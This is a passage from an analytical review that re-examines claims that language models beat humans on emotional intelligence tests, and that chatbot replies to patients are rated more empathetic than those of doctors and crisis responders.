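These online studies also provide a second human average for each test, and the size of the models' lead depends on which average we use. On the STEM, the 112 Australian students in the 2008 validation study averaged 52%, while the 90 British and American adults who took the short form online averaged 69%. The models scored 78%, which is 26 points above the students and 9 above the online adults. When we use the online averages, the lead shrinks from 30 points to 21 on GECo management and from 18 to 15 on the STEU. It barely changes on the GEMOK-Blends (18 to 17) and grows slightly on GECo regulation (30 to 32). Averaged over the five tests, the lead falls from 25 points to about 19.

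The STEM scores are hard to compare because the models answered all 44 items and the online participants only 18. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Psychometric Properties and Criterion Validity of STEU-B and STEM-B in Chinese Context*, concluded that the short forms contain the easier items, since people score higher on them. The 904 Chinese employees in that study averaged 60% on the short STEM, so scores also depend on who takes the test. For a fair comparison, the models and a single group of people would have to answer the same items.

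A bigger problem may be that the 52% comes from a different scoring method. Schlegel and colleagues counted each STEM answer as right or wrong. But MacCann, who developed the test, reports in the slides *What are the Optimum Test Development Decisions for Making Situational Judgment Tests* that each answer on the original multiple-choice version earned the proportion of experts who had picked it, as under the MSCEIT's expert key. With that method, even someone who always agreed with the majority of the eleven experts would score well below 100%. According to the slides, 112 people took this version, the same number as in the human norm. Yan and colleagues also describe proportional scoring as the usual method for the STEM.

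The spread of the students' scores supports this suspicion. Their standard deviation was 7 points. If all 112 students had been exactly equally able, luck alone would have spread their scores by about that much on 44 right-or-wrong questions:

√(0.52 × 0.48 / 44) ≈ 0.075

That would leave almost no room for real differences between people, and the online group had a standard deviation of 14 points on the short form. So the 52% is probably an average of expert proportions, and the students would have scored higher if the researchers had marked their answers the same way as the models'.

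The STEU doesn't have this problem, because its theory-based key has always marked answers right or wrong. But its 60% norm also looks low. Austin gave the full test to 331 students at a British university, who averaged 28.46 out of 42, or 68%. The Sydney students in Williams and Rosman's study averaged 71%. The models' 78% is 7 to 10 points above these averages, and ChatGPT-4's 72% is only 1 to 4 points above them.

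Then there is the size of the effect. Schlegel and colleagues report a standardized mean difference of 4.08 on the STEM. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large. The figure comes from dividing the 26-point gap by a standard deviation that pools the spread of the human scores with the spread of the models' scores:

(0.78 − 0.52) / 0.0638 = 4.08

The researchers treated 60 runs, ten from each of the six models, as if they were 60 test-takers. People's scores vary because people differ in ability, whereas a model's scores vary between runs mostly because it generates text with some randomness. DeepSeek V3 got the same score on the GEMOK-Blends in all ten runs, and the analysis counted this as ten test-takers with identical scores. Running each model 100 times would have made the result look even more certain without adding any new models. The researchers had originally planned to give each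 test to ChatGPT-4 once. Repeating the runs was a good way to check its consistency, but repeated runs aren't a population that can be compared with a human one.

It makes more sense to measure the average model's lead over people in standard deviations of the human scores. For the STEM, the 2008 norm gives a lead of 0.26 / 0.07, or 3.7 standard deviations, but the doubts about that norm apply here too. The online group gives 0.09 / 0.14, or about 0.6. If scores follow a bell curve, a lead of 3.7 means practically nobody would beat the average model, while a lead of 0.6 means roughly one person in four would. The second figure is also rough because the test forms differ, but it is much more believable.

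### How well do the tests measure people?

Four of the five original tests had an alpha below 0.7 in the online studies. Two of them were short forms, but that doesn't fully explain the low values, since Austin found an alpha of 0.48 for the full STEU and only 0.58 after dropping the 12 worst items. In the online studies, people's scores on an original test also correlated only weakly with their scores on another emotional intelligence test (0.32 on average) and with their scores on a vocabulary test (0.24). If both emotional intelligence tests measured one clear ability, the first correlation should be much higher than the second.

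Defenders of the tests reply that alpha is the wrong measure of reliability. *Validity evidence for the situational judgment test paradigm in emotional intelligence measurement* (Libbrecht and Lievens, 2012) argues that situational judgment tests measure several things at once, so a good test can have items that don't agree closely, and that it is better to check whether people get similar scores when they retake the test. In its pilot study, 32 psychology students took the tests twice, two weeks apart, and their scores correlated at 0.72 for the STEU and 0.85 for the STEM.

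The data on ChatGPT's items somewhat support this reply. In standard test theory, measurement error limits the correlation between two tests to the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If alpha captured reliability fully, the original STEU and ChatGPT's version could correlate at no more than √(0.41 × 0.11), or 0.21, but they correlated at 0.42. With 94 participants, some of that may be chance, but alpha probably understates these tests' reliability.

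An unreliable test distorts comparisons between individuals more than comparisons between averages. Anna may score above Ben by luck, but over a hundred people luck mostly cancels out. Low reliability therefore can't explain a gap of 15 or 20 points between the models' average and people's, though it remains unclear what the gap reflects.

High scores may reflect learned verbal knowledge. In *New Approaches to Measuring Emotional Intelligence*, MacCann (2006) tested 181 psychology students and found that emotional understanding and management, taken together, correlated at 0.73 with crystallized intelligence after correcting for measurement error. Crystallized intelligence is the knowledge people acquire through education and experience, and psychologists often measure it with vocabulary tests. MacCann concluded that emotional understanding and management probably form a distinct ability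 within crystallized intelligence. If so, language models should do well on these tests, because they have learned from more text than any person could read.

Vocabulary doesn't fully explain the scores, though. Austin found no significant correlation between the STEM and a vocabulary test, and controlling for intelligence scores hardly changed the correlations between the emotional intelligence tests. Austin's more damaging criticism is about the form of the questions. People taking an intelligence test have to solve actual problems, but someone answering an emotional intelligence item about a friend moving overseas only has to say what would help, not cope with the loss.

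A high score could also mean that a model has learned what Western psychologists recommend. Austin points out that a STEU answer is correct only according to one version of appraisal theory, and the models were presumably trained on a good deal of psychology. Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that the tests come from Australia and Switzerland, and that norms for showing and regulating feelings differ across cultures.

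There is good evidence that the tests' answer keys aren't merely a Western convention. Yan and colleagues translated the short STEM and STEU into Chinese, kept the original keys, and gave the tests to employees of one technology company. The employees' average scores were close to those in Western samples, and each item helped to distinguish higher scorers from lower scorers. Those who did better on the STEM reported less psychological strain (a correlation of −0.22) and got better performance ratings from their supervisors (0.21). The participants were young and mostly college-educated, so the study doesn't show that the keys work everywhere.

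### Does a score mean the same thing for a model?

Even if the tests measure emotional intelligence in people, they might measure something else in a language model. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare testing a model this way to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot had died.

The comparison is about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it is meant to measure. Test developers establish it by studying people. They check, for example, that those who do well on the test also do well on related tests, and that the items go together in the way their theory predicts. This evidence applies to the kind of people they studied. To carry a test over to a new group, researchers need to check what psychologists call measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues start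 from a simple model of how someone answers an item:

answer to item *i* = αᵢ + λᵢ × ability + noise

Here αᵢ reflects how easy the item is (it is unrelated to Cronbach's alpha), and λᵢ reflects how strongly the answer depends on the ability that the test is supposed to measure. Measurement invariance holds if belonging to a group makes no difference once we know a test-taker's ability:

P(answers | ability, group) = P(answers | ability)

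A person and a model with equal emotional understanding should have the same chance of getting each item right. If they don't, a difference in their total scores may come from the items rather than from their emotional understanding.

A model could get full marks on the GECo regulation test without considering the situation at all. The two unhealthy thoughts in each item are always examples of catastrophizing, brooding, blaming oneself or blaming others, so the model would only need to learn to reject those four. People's answers also reflect their habits, because the test asks what they *would* think. MacCann summarizes evidence that people's scores are more closely related to personality when a test asks what they would do, and to intelligence when it asks what is most effective. The models' biggest lead could therefore come from comparing people's habits with the models' knowledge of which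 four kinds of thought to reject. This objection applies less to the GECo management test, because each type of response is correct equally often.

Schlegel and colleagues didn't test for measurement invariance, and six models would be far too few to test it. Researchers have often found that it fails on other tests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarizes a study in which three models took a standard personality questionnaire and tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites. Their answers also lacked the five-part structure that human answers have. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores didn't match how the models behaved in practical tasks, and models with better scores sometimes behaved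 worse.

Unlike these tests of attitudes and traits, emotional intelligence tests have correct answers, and a habit of agreeing with everything doesn't help anyone choose between relief and regret. But having correct answers doesn't guarantee that a test works the same way for different groups. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) compared families of language models on MMLU, which also has an answer key. Among models of similar overall ability, between 30% and 45% of the questions were noticeably easier for one family than for another. If tests can work differently for two kinds of language model, they probably don't work identically for models and people.

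A failure of invariance doesn't prove that the ability is missing. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) notes that a poor statistical fit may also mean that the method doesn't suit the model. Some claims don't need invariance, such as a count of how many STEM items a model gets right. Researchers need it only to claim that the model has *more of the same ability* than people, which is how headlines usually present the result.

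### What happens when the items change?

Researchers can investigate how a model reaches its answers by slightly changing a question in a way that should or shouldn't affect the answer. They have done this with tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. In a typical false-belief task, a bag contains popcorn but is labelled "chocolate", so someone who hasn't looked inside should expect chocolate. Schlegel and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Tomer Ullman, who found that trivial changes to such tasks made language models fail. When the bag was transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still answered that she would expect chocolate. It had apparently learned how such stories usually go and overlooked the change.

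That model is now several generations old. Schlegel and colleagues also cite Michal Kosinski's 2024 finding that newer models did better than older ones on false-belief tasks. Kosinski attributes the gain to better language skills, and Schlegel and colleagues suggest that emotional intelligence scores may rise for the same reason. Even so, more recent models may still reach high accuracy through shortcuts. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, describes results in which reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 matched human accuracy but often relied on rules that the test designers hadn't intended.

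*The Personalization Trap* (2025) applies the idea to the emotional intelligence tests themselves. The researchers gave models the STEU and a version of the STEM reworded as requests for advice, so that a question about Alex's anxiety before a presentation became "I'm feeling anxious about my upcoming presentation. What should I do?" They also gave the models profiles of the supposed users. The correct answers shouldn't depend on the profile, but the researchers found that the profiles altered the models' emotional reasoning. In real life, a person's circumstances can be a good reason to change one's advice, but these tests have a fixed key, so a score obtained without a profile may not hold for a chatbot that remembers its users.

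Asking a model to explain its answers doesn't settle the question either. In the study by Vzorin and colleagues, GPT-4 gave a clear and explicit argument for two of the six wrong answers it explained. A good explanation is therefore weak evidence both that the answer is right and that the model reached it by sound reasoning.

### What remains of the result?

Schlegel and colleagues counter that people and models may use the cues in the text in similar ways, since items that people find easy also tend to be easier for the models. That is possible, but the correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between items. It could also arise without any similarity in reasoning, because sensible people and sensible models will both lose points on items with a debatable answer key and do well on items where the situation is obvious.

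The higher scores of newer models are also ambiguous evidence. ChatGPT-o1 averaged 84% on the five tests and the older ChatGPT-4 averaged 79%, as we would expect if understanding improves with general ability. But newer models have usually also learned from more text, including more articles about these tests. The improvement was also uneven, since o1 scored 74% on GECo management and ChatGPT-4 scored 82%. The results on *NICE* are more convincing because its situations are new, dating from 2026. The five models averaged slightly higher than people on them, although the human group was tiny.

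The models therefore did outscore people, but by less and on a narrower task than the headline result suggests. Given a short written description of an ordinary situation, models from late 2024 chose the answer recommended by experts or psychological theory more often than the average person did. Their lead was probably between 7 and 21 points on four of the five tests. On the fifth, GECo regulation, the comparison with people is too uncertain to estimate a lead. Such scores are good evidence of broad knowledge about what people typically feel and which responses usually help, but poor evidence that a model has the same ability as a person with the same score or would use its knowledge well in a conversation.

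## How often are chatbot replies rated more empathetic than those of health professionals?

In most published comparisons, raters found chatbots' written replies to patients more empathetic than those of health professionals. The size of the difference varies widely, depending on who wrote the human replies and who rated them.

### ChatGPT and the doctors of r/AskDocs

The best-known comparison used questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum with about 474,000 members. Anyone can post a medical question, and moderators check the credentials of the health professionals who volunteer answers. Ayers and colleagues randomly drew 195 questions from October 2022 that a verified doctor had answered. In December 2022, they pasted each question into a new session of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They deleted giveaway phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence" and put the doctor's and chatbot's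 replies to each question in random order.

Three health professionals then read each question with both replies, for a total of 585 evaluations. They picked the better reply and rated both for quality and empathy on 5-point scales. They preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of the evaluations. Its replies averaged 3.65 for empathy, between "moderately empathetic" and "empathetic", while the doctors' replies averaged 2.15, just above "slightly empathetic". ChatGPT's replies also averaged higher for quality, at 4.13 compared with 3.26.

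The claim that ChatGPT was ten times as empathetic as doctors comes from the share of replies with an average rating of at least 4, meaning "empathetic" or "very empathetic". That share was 45.1% for ChatGPT and 4.6% for the doctors, a ratio of 9.8. But the doctors' 4.6% was only nine of 195 replies, and if five more had reached 4, the ratio would have fallen to about 6. The 1.5-point gap between the average ratings is a more stable measure of ChatGPT's lead.

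In one exchange, someone had splashed bleach in an eye, which was now dry and irritated, and was afraid of going blind. The doctor wrote that it sounded as if the person would be fine, said to flush an eye whenever a chemical gets into it, and gave the number for Poison Control. ChatGPT began by expressing sympathy, then explained how to rinse the eye for at least 15 minutes, listed symptoms that needed immediate attention, and ended by saying blindness was unlikely. All three evaluators preferred ChatGPT's reply and rated it 4.67 for empathy on average, compared with 2.33 for the doctor's.

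ChatGPT's advantage was less clear for some questions. When someone asked about a cough that had lasted three or four weeks, two of the three evaluators preferred the doctor's reply, and the empathy ratings were almost equal. For a question about a head injury, the evaluators rated the quality of the doctor's information slightly higher, but all three preferred ChatGPT's much warmer reply.

The doctors were volunteers answering strangers, and their replies averaged 52 words, compared with 211 for ChatGPT's, which may have made them seem colder. Doctors who know their patients might write differently. The evaluators also didn't check ChatGPT's replies for accuracy or invented information, so their quality ratings reflect only a general impression.

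### Who were the evaluators?

Five of the study's authors rated the replies: nurse practitioner Jessica Kelley and doctors Dennis Faix, Aaron Goodman, Michael Hogarth and Davey Smith. Faix and Smith had also helped to design the study. Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that using coauthors as evaluators could have biased the ratings. The evaluators weren't told who had written each reply, but they presumably knew that each pair contained one from ChatGPT, and its longer, tidier reply would have been easy to spot.

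Readers of the news coverage could easily have missed that co-authors rated the replies. *Study finds ChatGPT outperforms physicians in providing high-quality, empathetic advice*, the press release from Ayers's institute, the Qualcomm Institute, describes the evaluators as a panel of licensed healthcare professionals. It quotes four of the five as co-authors, including Goodman, who called ChatGPT "a prescription I'd like to give to my inbox", but doesn't mention that they did the rating.

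Independent raters have since confirmed the lead but found it smaller. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) showed 65 of the same questions to 1,454 American adults. Each participant imagined being the patient and rated one reply. ChatGPT's replies averaged 3.25 for empathy and the doctors' averaged 2.60, a gap of 0.65 points compared with the earlier gap of 1.5.

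Ruben and colleagues report an effect size of 0.56, calculated by dividing the gap by the spread of the differences within pairs. An ordinary standardized mean difference (SMD), which divides the gap by the spread of the scores, is about 0.83. The SMD for the original ratings is 1.91, so the lead shrank by more than half.

The evaluators' involvement in the study may not be the only reason. They also saw the two replies side by side, which probably made curt replies look worse than they would alone. Ruben and colleagues also told some participants that a chatbot had written the reply and others that a doctor had, whether or not this was true. Within each group, ChatGPT's lead was about one point, which is hard to reconcile with the overall lead of 0.65. Both figures are smaller than its lead in the original study.

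### What the pooled studies found

The 15 studies in the review by Howcroft and colleagues appeared in 2023 and 2024. In 13 of them, raters judged at least one chatbot significantly more empathetic than the health professionals. The reviewers could pool 13 studies, 12 that favored the chatbots and one that favored the doctors. The pooled standardized mean difference was 0.87 in favor of the chatbots, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.20.

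Howcroft and colleagues translate this into a 73% chance that a ChatGPT reply will seem more empathetic than a health professional's. To see where the figure comes from, imagine drawing one reply of each kind at random and subtracting the professional's rating from the chatbot's. If ratings in both groups follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ, the difference has these properties:

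average difference = 0.87 × σ

standard deviation of the difference = √(σ² + σ²) = 1.414 × σ

The second line is larger than σ because both ratings vary. The chatbot's reply wins whenever the difference is above zero, and zero lies 0.87 / 1.414 = 0.615 standard deviations below the average difference. In a bell curve, 73% of values lie above that point:

P(chatbot rated higher) = Φ(SMD / √2) = Φ(0.615) ≈ 0.73

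Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. If the groups did not differ, the result would be 50%. A pooled figure of 73% means that the professional's reply would still be rated more empathetic in about one pairing in four. Real ratings on a 5-point scale produce many ties, which the formula does not account for.

The table applies the same formula to each of the 13 pooled studies:

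| Questions about | Human responders | Model | SMD | Chance that the chatbot's reply is rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient complaints | Patient relations officers | GPT-4 | 2.08 | 93% |
| General health (r/AskDocs) | Doctors | GPT-3.5 | 1.91 | 91% |
| General health (German website) | Doctors | GPT-4 | 1.44 | 85% |
| Laboratory results | Doctors | GPT-4 | 1.44 | 85% |
| Thyroid conditions | Surgeons | GPT-4 | 1.42 | 84% |
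| Mental health | Licensed professionals | GPT-4 | 0.97 | 75% |
| Breast reconstruction | Plastic surgeons and other clinicians | GPT-4 | 0.83 | 72% |
| Autism | Doctors | GPT-4 | 0.80 | 71% |
| Hospital reception | Nurses | GPT-3.5 | 0.79 | 71% |
| Internal medicine | Doctors, nurses and other staff | GPT-4 | 0.48 | 63% |
| Lupus | Rheumatologists | GPT-4 | 0.23 | 56% |
| Multiple sclerosis | Neurologists | GPT-3.5 | 0.15 | 54% |
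| Skin conditions | Dermatologists | GPT-3.5 | −0.99 | 24% |

These percentages don't measure how often people would choose the chatbot's reply. For r/AskDocs the formula gives 91%, but evaluators preferred ChatGPT's reply only 78.6% of the time when choosing the better reply overall, rather than the more empathetic one. The SMD also comes from averages of three evaluators' ratings. Averaging removes some of their disagreement, which makes the spread smaller and the SMD larger than it would be for individual ratings.

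The results vary far more than chance would produce. Howcroft and colleagues found an I² of 97%, where I² is the share of the variation between studies that goes beyond what random sampling would produce. The variation was roughly 30 times what we would expect if every study were measuring the same underlying lead. The confidence interval of 0.54 to 1.20 is for the *average* lead. A hospital can't use it to predict the results for its own staff and patients, and nine of the 13 results fall outside it.

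It isn't clear that the results differ because some studies used a newer model. The nine GPT-4 studies averaged 1.03 and the four GPT-3.5 studies averaged 0.51, but this gap could be due to chance, and the GPT-3.5 average includes the dermatology result. OpenAI has since replaced both models several times, so none of these figures describes a current chatbot.

The way researchers measured empathy may matter more. Only the multiple sclerosis study used a validated questionnaire, the ten-item Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) measure. It found the smallest lead among the studies that favored the chatbot, 1.38 points on a scale from 10 to 50. That is about a third of a point on a 10-point scale, whereas Howcroft and colleagues estimate the average lead at two points. With only one such study, we can't tell whether a validated questionnaire would shrink the lead elsewhere.

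The reviewers rated the risk of bias as moderate in nine studies and serious in the other six. Four studies used Reddit. People often post there because they can't easily get care, and they may ask different questions from ordinary patients. In two others, a human expert checked the chatbot's messages and blocked unsafe ones, so those ratings are not for a chatbot working alone.

### Why did dermatologists do better?

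The two studies that favored humans were both about skin conditions, but they have little else in common. *Comparing the Quality of ChatGPT- and Physician-Generated Responses to Patients' Dermatologic Questions* (2024) is the source of the −0.99 in the table. It compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions patients had sent through a clinic's online portal with the answers their own dermatologists had given. Doctors rated the dermatologists' replies significantly more empathetic. Raters without medical training also tended to favor the dermatologists' replies, but the difference could have been due to chance.

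Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI in health*, randomly assigned 18 people with real skin concerns to a live chat with either a dermatologist or Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical language model, with a dermatologist supervising it. The researchers counted expressions of appreciation, acknowledgment and compassion in the transcripts, rather than having anyone rate the replies for empathy. The dermatologists used more of these expressions in total, though the model used more expressions of compassion. A count of phrases from 18 conversations is weak evidence about which was more empathetic.

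Li and colleagues suggest that the model fell short because they hadn't prompted it to use empathetic language. That can't be the whole explanation, since Howcroft and colleagues report that researchers in the other studies hadn't either.

A plausible reason for the portal result is that the dermatologists were answering their own patients and could see their records. They could refer to an earlier visit or a failed treatment, while ChatGPT had only the message. Skin conditions are probably not the reason. Clinicians answered their own patients in only one other of the 15 studies, the internal medicine study, where GPT-4 led by 0.48. Both results are well below the average of 0.87, as we would expect if knowing a patient helps a clinician write a more empathetic reply. But two studies are too few to establish that, and they also differed in the model, the specialty and the raters.

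### Do patients agree with doctors?

No recipients rated the replies in these 15 studies, but some raters were other patients with the same condition, who may notice different things from doctors. For the German website, *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (2024) reports that doctors gave GPT-4's answers 4.49 out of 5 for empathy and the human experts' answers 3.07. Sixty-four patients rated both slightly lower, at 4.18 and 2.70, but the gap was about the same.

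Patients with cancer came to a very different conclusion in a later study. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, collected 4,257 records of written consultations from 17 Chinese oncologists, including consultations with patients they already knew. They gave GPT-4 the patients' messages along with their age, symptoms, test results and treatment history. Three oncologists and 20 patients with cancer then rated the replies. The table shows the percentage of replies that each panel rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for empathy:

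| Raters | Type of question | Oncologists' replies | GPT-4's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncologists | Explaining symptoms or test results | 6 | 76 |
| Oncologists | Deciding on treatment | 30 | 47 |
| Patients | Explaining symptoms or test results | 62 | 57 |
| Patients | Deciding on treatment | 70 | 17 |

The two panels read the same replies and reached opposite conclusions. If Bai and colleagues had asked only the oncologists, they would have reported clearly higher empathy ratings for the chatbot, as Ayers and colleagues did after asking only health professionals.

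Trust may explain some of the disagreement. On treatment decisions, the patients found 93% of the oncologists' replies at least moderately trustworthy, but only 51% of GPT-4's. Patients who doubt a reply's advice may find its kind words insincere. Bai and colleagues had removed the chatbot's disclaimers and its recommendations to seek professional advice, so those can't have put the patients off.

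This is one study with 20 volunteers who hadn't sent the messages themselves. Patients don't always prefer the human reply. Those in the German study favored the chatbot, and those in the thyroid study favored it more strongly than the surgeons did. But health professionals' ratings can't substitute for patients' ratings, especially when the question is about a serious decision.

### A second meta-analysis

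*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies published up to March 2025. Pooling four of them gave a standardized mean difference (SMD) of 1.02, with a confidence interval from 0.44 to 1.60 and heterogeneity (I²) of 73%. By the same formula as before, this corresponds to a 76% chance that the chatbot's reply gets the higher rating, close to the 73% that Howcroft and colleagues found.

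This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two reviews mostly use the same data. Three of the four pooled studies, those on the German website, autism and multiple sclerosis, are also in the earlier meta-analysis. The fourth, according to the results section, is a Chinese study on inflammatory bowel disease, whose raters found no real difference in empathy between ChatGPT (3.98) and the gastroenterologists (3.95).

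The pooled figure is also hard to reproduce. Howcroft and colleagues calculated SMDs of 1.44, 0.80 and 0.15 for the three shared studies. The fourth study, on bowel disease, has an SMD of about zero, so the simple average is 0.6, well below the published 1.02. Richter and colleagues used a random-effects analysis, which weights studies differently, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. In describing their methods, they list the r/AskDocs study instead of the bowel disease study. That substitution would raise the average to 1.08, close to the published figure, but all four studies would then come from the earlier meta-analysis. They also had to estimate some of the spreads, which could account for part of the discrepancy.

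The two reviews do agree that chatbots tend to be rated more empathetic. Richter and colleagues count six direct comparisons of chatbots with doctors, and raters found the chatbot significantly more empathetic in five. Both reviews also found that the evidence comes almost entirely from single written replies.

The autism study, which both reviews include, shows that raters can find a chatbot more empathetic than doctors and still prefer the doctors' answers. In that study, *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions* (2024), health professionals compared how doctors, ChatGPT and ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, answered questions in Chinese. ChatGPT averaged 3.64 for empathy, the doctors 3.13 and ERNIE Bot 3.11, so only ChatGPT outscored the doctors. But according to Richter and colleagues, the raters preferred the doctors' answers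 47% of the time and ChatGPT's 35%, and rated the doctors' answers as more useful.

### ChatGPT against crisis responders

Doctors aim to do more than comfort patients when they reply, so a fairer test of empathy would use people whose main job is emotional support. Ovsyannikova and colleagues ran such a test with volunteers from the Distress Centres of Greater Toronto, who train to answer calls from people in crisis.

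The researchers wrote ten short first-person accounts, five of good experiences and five of bad ones. Five crisis responders wrote a reply to each account, and the researchers asked an early 2024 version of GPT-4 for an empathetic response to each. In the third of four experiments, 247 people recruited online read each account with one human and one AI reply. They rated how well each reply reflected the writer's emotions, how compassionate it was and how impersonal it was. The researchers averaged the three ratings into a compassion score from 1 to 5. Participants also chose the reply that better addressed the experience.

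Participants who didn't know the source of the replies rated the AI replies 0.83 points higher for compassion and, on average, chose them in 74% of the pairs. The AI replies led for both good and bad experiences, but by more for bad ones.

The result doesn't show that GPT-4 would do better on a crisis line. The responders normally work by telephone, where they can ask questions and listen to a caller's voice. In the experiment they wrote a single reply to an invented account, so they couldn't use much of what they had learned. In a separate comparison, raters found their replies no more compassionate than those of five laypeople the researchers had picked as the best of ten writers. Either the training doesn't improve this kind of writing, or these ratings don't measure what it does improve. The experiment also included only five responders, and recruiting more raters wouldn't make them more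 representative of the profession.

Ovsyannikova and colleagues also tested whether telling participants that an AI wrote a reply affected their ratings. About half of the participants in the third experiment saw accurate labels on both replies. They rated the AI replies 0.38 points higher for compassion, less than half the lead without labels, and chose the AI reply in 62% of the pairs, compared with 74% without labels. In an earlier experiment, where laypeople wrote the human replies, the AI's lead was also smaller with labels (0.27 points) than without them (0.65 points).

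*AI-Generated Empathy*, a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, describes the same two effects in other studies. People rate AI-written text as more empathetic, but they give lower ratings to text they believe an AI wrote. In the experiments with crisis responders, the label reduced the AI's lead but did not eliminate it. However, the participants were judging replies to someone else's troubles, and a person seeking comfort may care more about whether the reply comes from a human.

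## Why do raters find the chatbots' replies more empathetic?

Chatbots usually write longer replies than doctors, never have other patients waiting, and are trained to write what people like to read. Any of these differences could raise their empathy ratings, even if they understand people no better than doctors. Reply length and doctors' haste probably explain part of the lead, but chatbots have also outscored people who wrote just as much or had good reason to try hard.

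### Are the replies just longer?

The r/AskDocs doctors wrote 52 words on average, compared with ChatGPT's 211. It is hard to acknowledge someone's fear, explain a symptom and offer reassurance in so little space. Readers may also take a long message as a sign of effort.

A 2024 study by Soroudi and colleagues, one of the 15 that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, varied the length of ChatGPT's answers. Medical students rated answers to questions about breast reconstruction. Plastic surgeons and other clinicians wrote some of the answers, and ChatGPT wrote others in a full and a brief version. The full versions were rated significantly more empathetic than the clinicians' answers, but the difference was not significant for the brief versions (P = 0.125).

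It would be a mistake to conclude that brevity removed the chatbot's lead. A P-value of 0.125 means that if the brief answers and the clinicians' answers were really equal, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight. That is too often to rule out chance, but it doesn't show that the answers were equal. The study was also small. Howcroft and colleagues put GPT-4's lead in it at 0.83 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 1.75. An interval that wide implies this standard error:

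(1.75 + 0.09) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.47

A lead has to be at least 1.96 standard errors, or 0.92 here, to count as significant. If the comparison with the brief answers was about as precise, even a lead of 0.87, the average in the meta-analysis, would not have counted as significant.

Howcroft and colleagues report that GPT-3's full answers outscored its brief ones, and that both outscored the clinicians' answers. Shortening a reply therefore seems to lower its rating, but we can't tell from this study whether the chatbot would still lead if its answers were the same length as the clinicians'.

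Longer replies don't seem to fully explain the chatbots' higher empathy ratings. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) hired freelancers with a background in psychology to answer 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. The freelancers' replies averaged 234 words, the same as GPT-4 Turbo's and more than Qwen2.5's (166) or Llama 3.1's (147). Raters still found all three models' replies more empathetic, with average ratings between 4.14 and 4.20, compared with 3.71 for the freelancers' replies.

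These leads are 0.37 to 0.45 standard deviations, about half the average lead over health professionals. Longer human replies may have narrowed the gap, but the writers and questions also differed.

Whether length makes the comparison unfair depends on what we want to know. A patient may find 200 words more comforting than 50, and a system that can always write 200 has a real advantage. But researchers need replies of similar length to find out whether a model chooses its words better than a person.

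### Lack of time or lack of skill?

In *AI is beating doctors at empathy*, Howick (2025) blames the health system. Howick, who co-wrote the review by Howcroft and colleagues, points out that doctors spend about a third of their time on paperwork and electronic records and have to follow set protocols. At least a third of general practitioners worldwide report burnout, which makes empathy hard to sustain. Howick argues that health systems have made doctors work like robots, so it isn't surprising that AI does better.

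If lack of time and energy were the whole explanation, people with enough of both should match the chatbots. Li, Herderich and colleagues tested a similar idea in *Exploring human and AI emotional support through reframing of negative situations*, a project with 3,740 participants. They studied cognitive reappraisal, which means finding a less painful way to see a situation. In one scenario, a friend promises to buy you dinner for your birthday and then forgets, which makes you feel unwanted. A helpful reappraisal might be that she probably had a busy week, and that her offer shows she cares.

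GPT-4 wrote better reappraisals than people trained in the technique. Offering people incentives made them spend more time on the task, but the gap did not close. GPT-4 also did better in live exchanges, where the person with the problem rated the help. *AI Helps Human Caregivers Reframe Patient Experiences* (Sidik, 2026) reports that participants found GPT-4's reappraisals more effective, empathetic and novel than 80% of the human ones.

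An earlier abstract from the project states its conclusion in its title, *Skill but not Effort Drive GPT Overperformance over Humans in Cognitive Reframing*. That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't refute Howick's argument. The participants weren't burned-out doctors at the end of a shift, and an incentive can lead people to spend more time on a reply without relieving their emotional exhaustion. Writing a good reappraisal is also only part of responding with empathy. A direct test of Howick's argument would give some doctors protected time to answer messages and compare their replies with those of colleagues on a normal schedule.

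Both explanations may be partly right. Bad working conditions could widen the chatbots' lead over doctors, but they can't explain a lead over paid freelancers or people with an incentive to do well. Those people had enough time, so the difference is more likely to be in what they wrote.

### A recipe for sounding empathetic

Gueorguieva and colleagues identified ten things that people and models do in supportive messages. The table illustrates them with invented replies to someone who has just missed out on a promotion:

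| Move | Example |
|---|---|
| Emotional expression (X) | "I'm so sorry." |
| Validation (V) | "Anyone would be upset about this." |
| Paraphrasing (P) | "You worked for this for two years and they picked someone else." |
| Empowerment (E) | "You're strong enough to get past this." |
| Reappraisal (R) | "The decision may have had little to do with you." |
| Information (I) | "Many companies review promotions twice a year." |
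| Advice (A) | "Ask your manager what was missing." |
| Self-disclosure | "The same thing happened to me." |
| Assistance | "Call me tonight if you want to talk." |
| Questioning | "How do you feel about staying there?" |

The models used a few of these moves in almost every reply. At least 97% of their replies to the 101 posts paraphrased the problem, at least 90% validated the person's feelings, and at least 89% gave advice. The models rarely asked a question or offered help, and they never claimed a similar experience, whereas 17% of the freelancers' replies did.

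The order was predictable too. Most of the models' replies began with this pattern:

X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+

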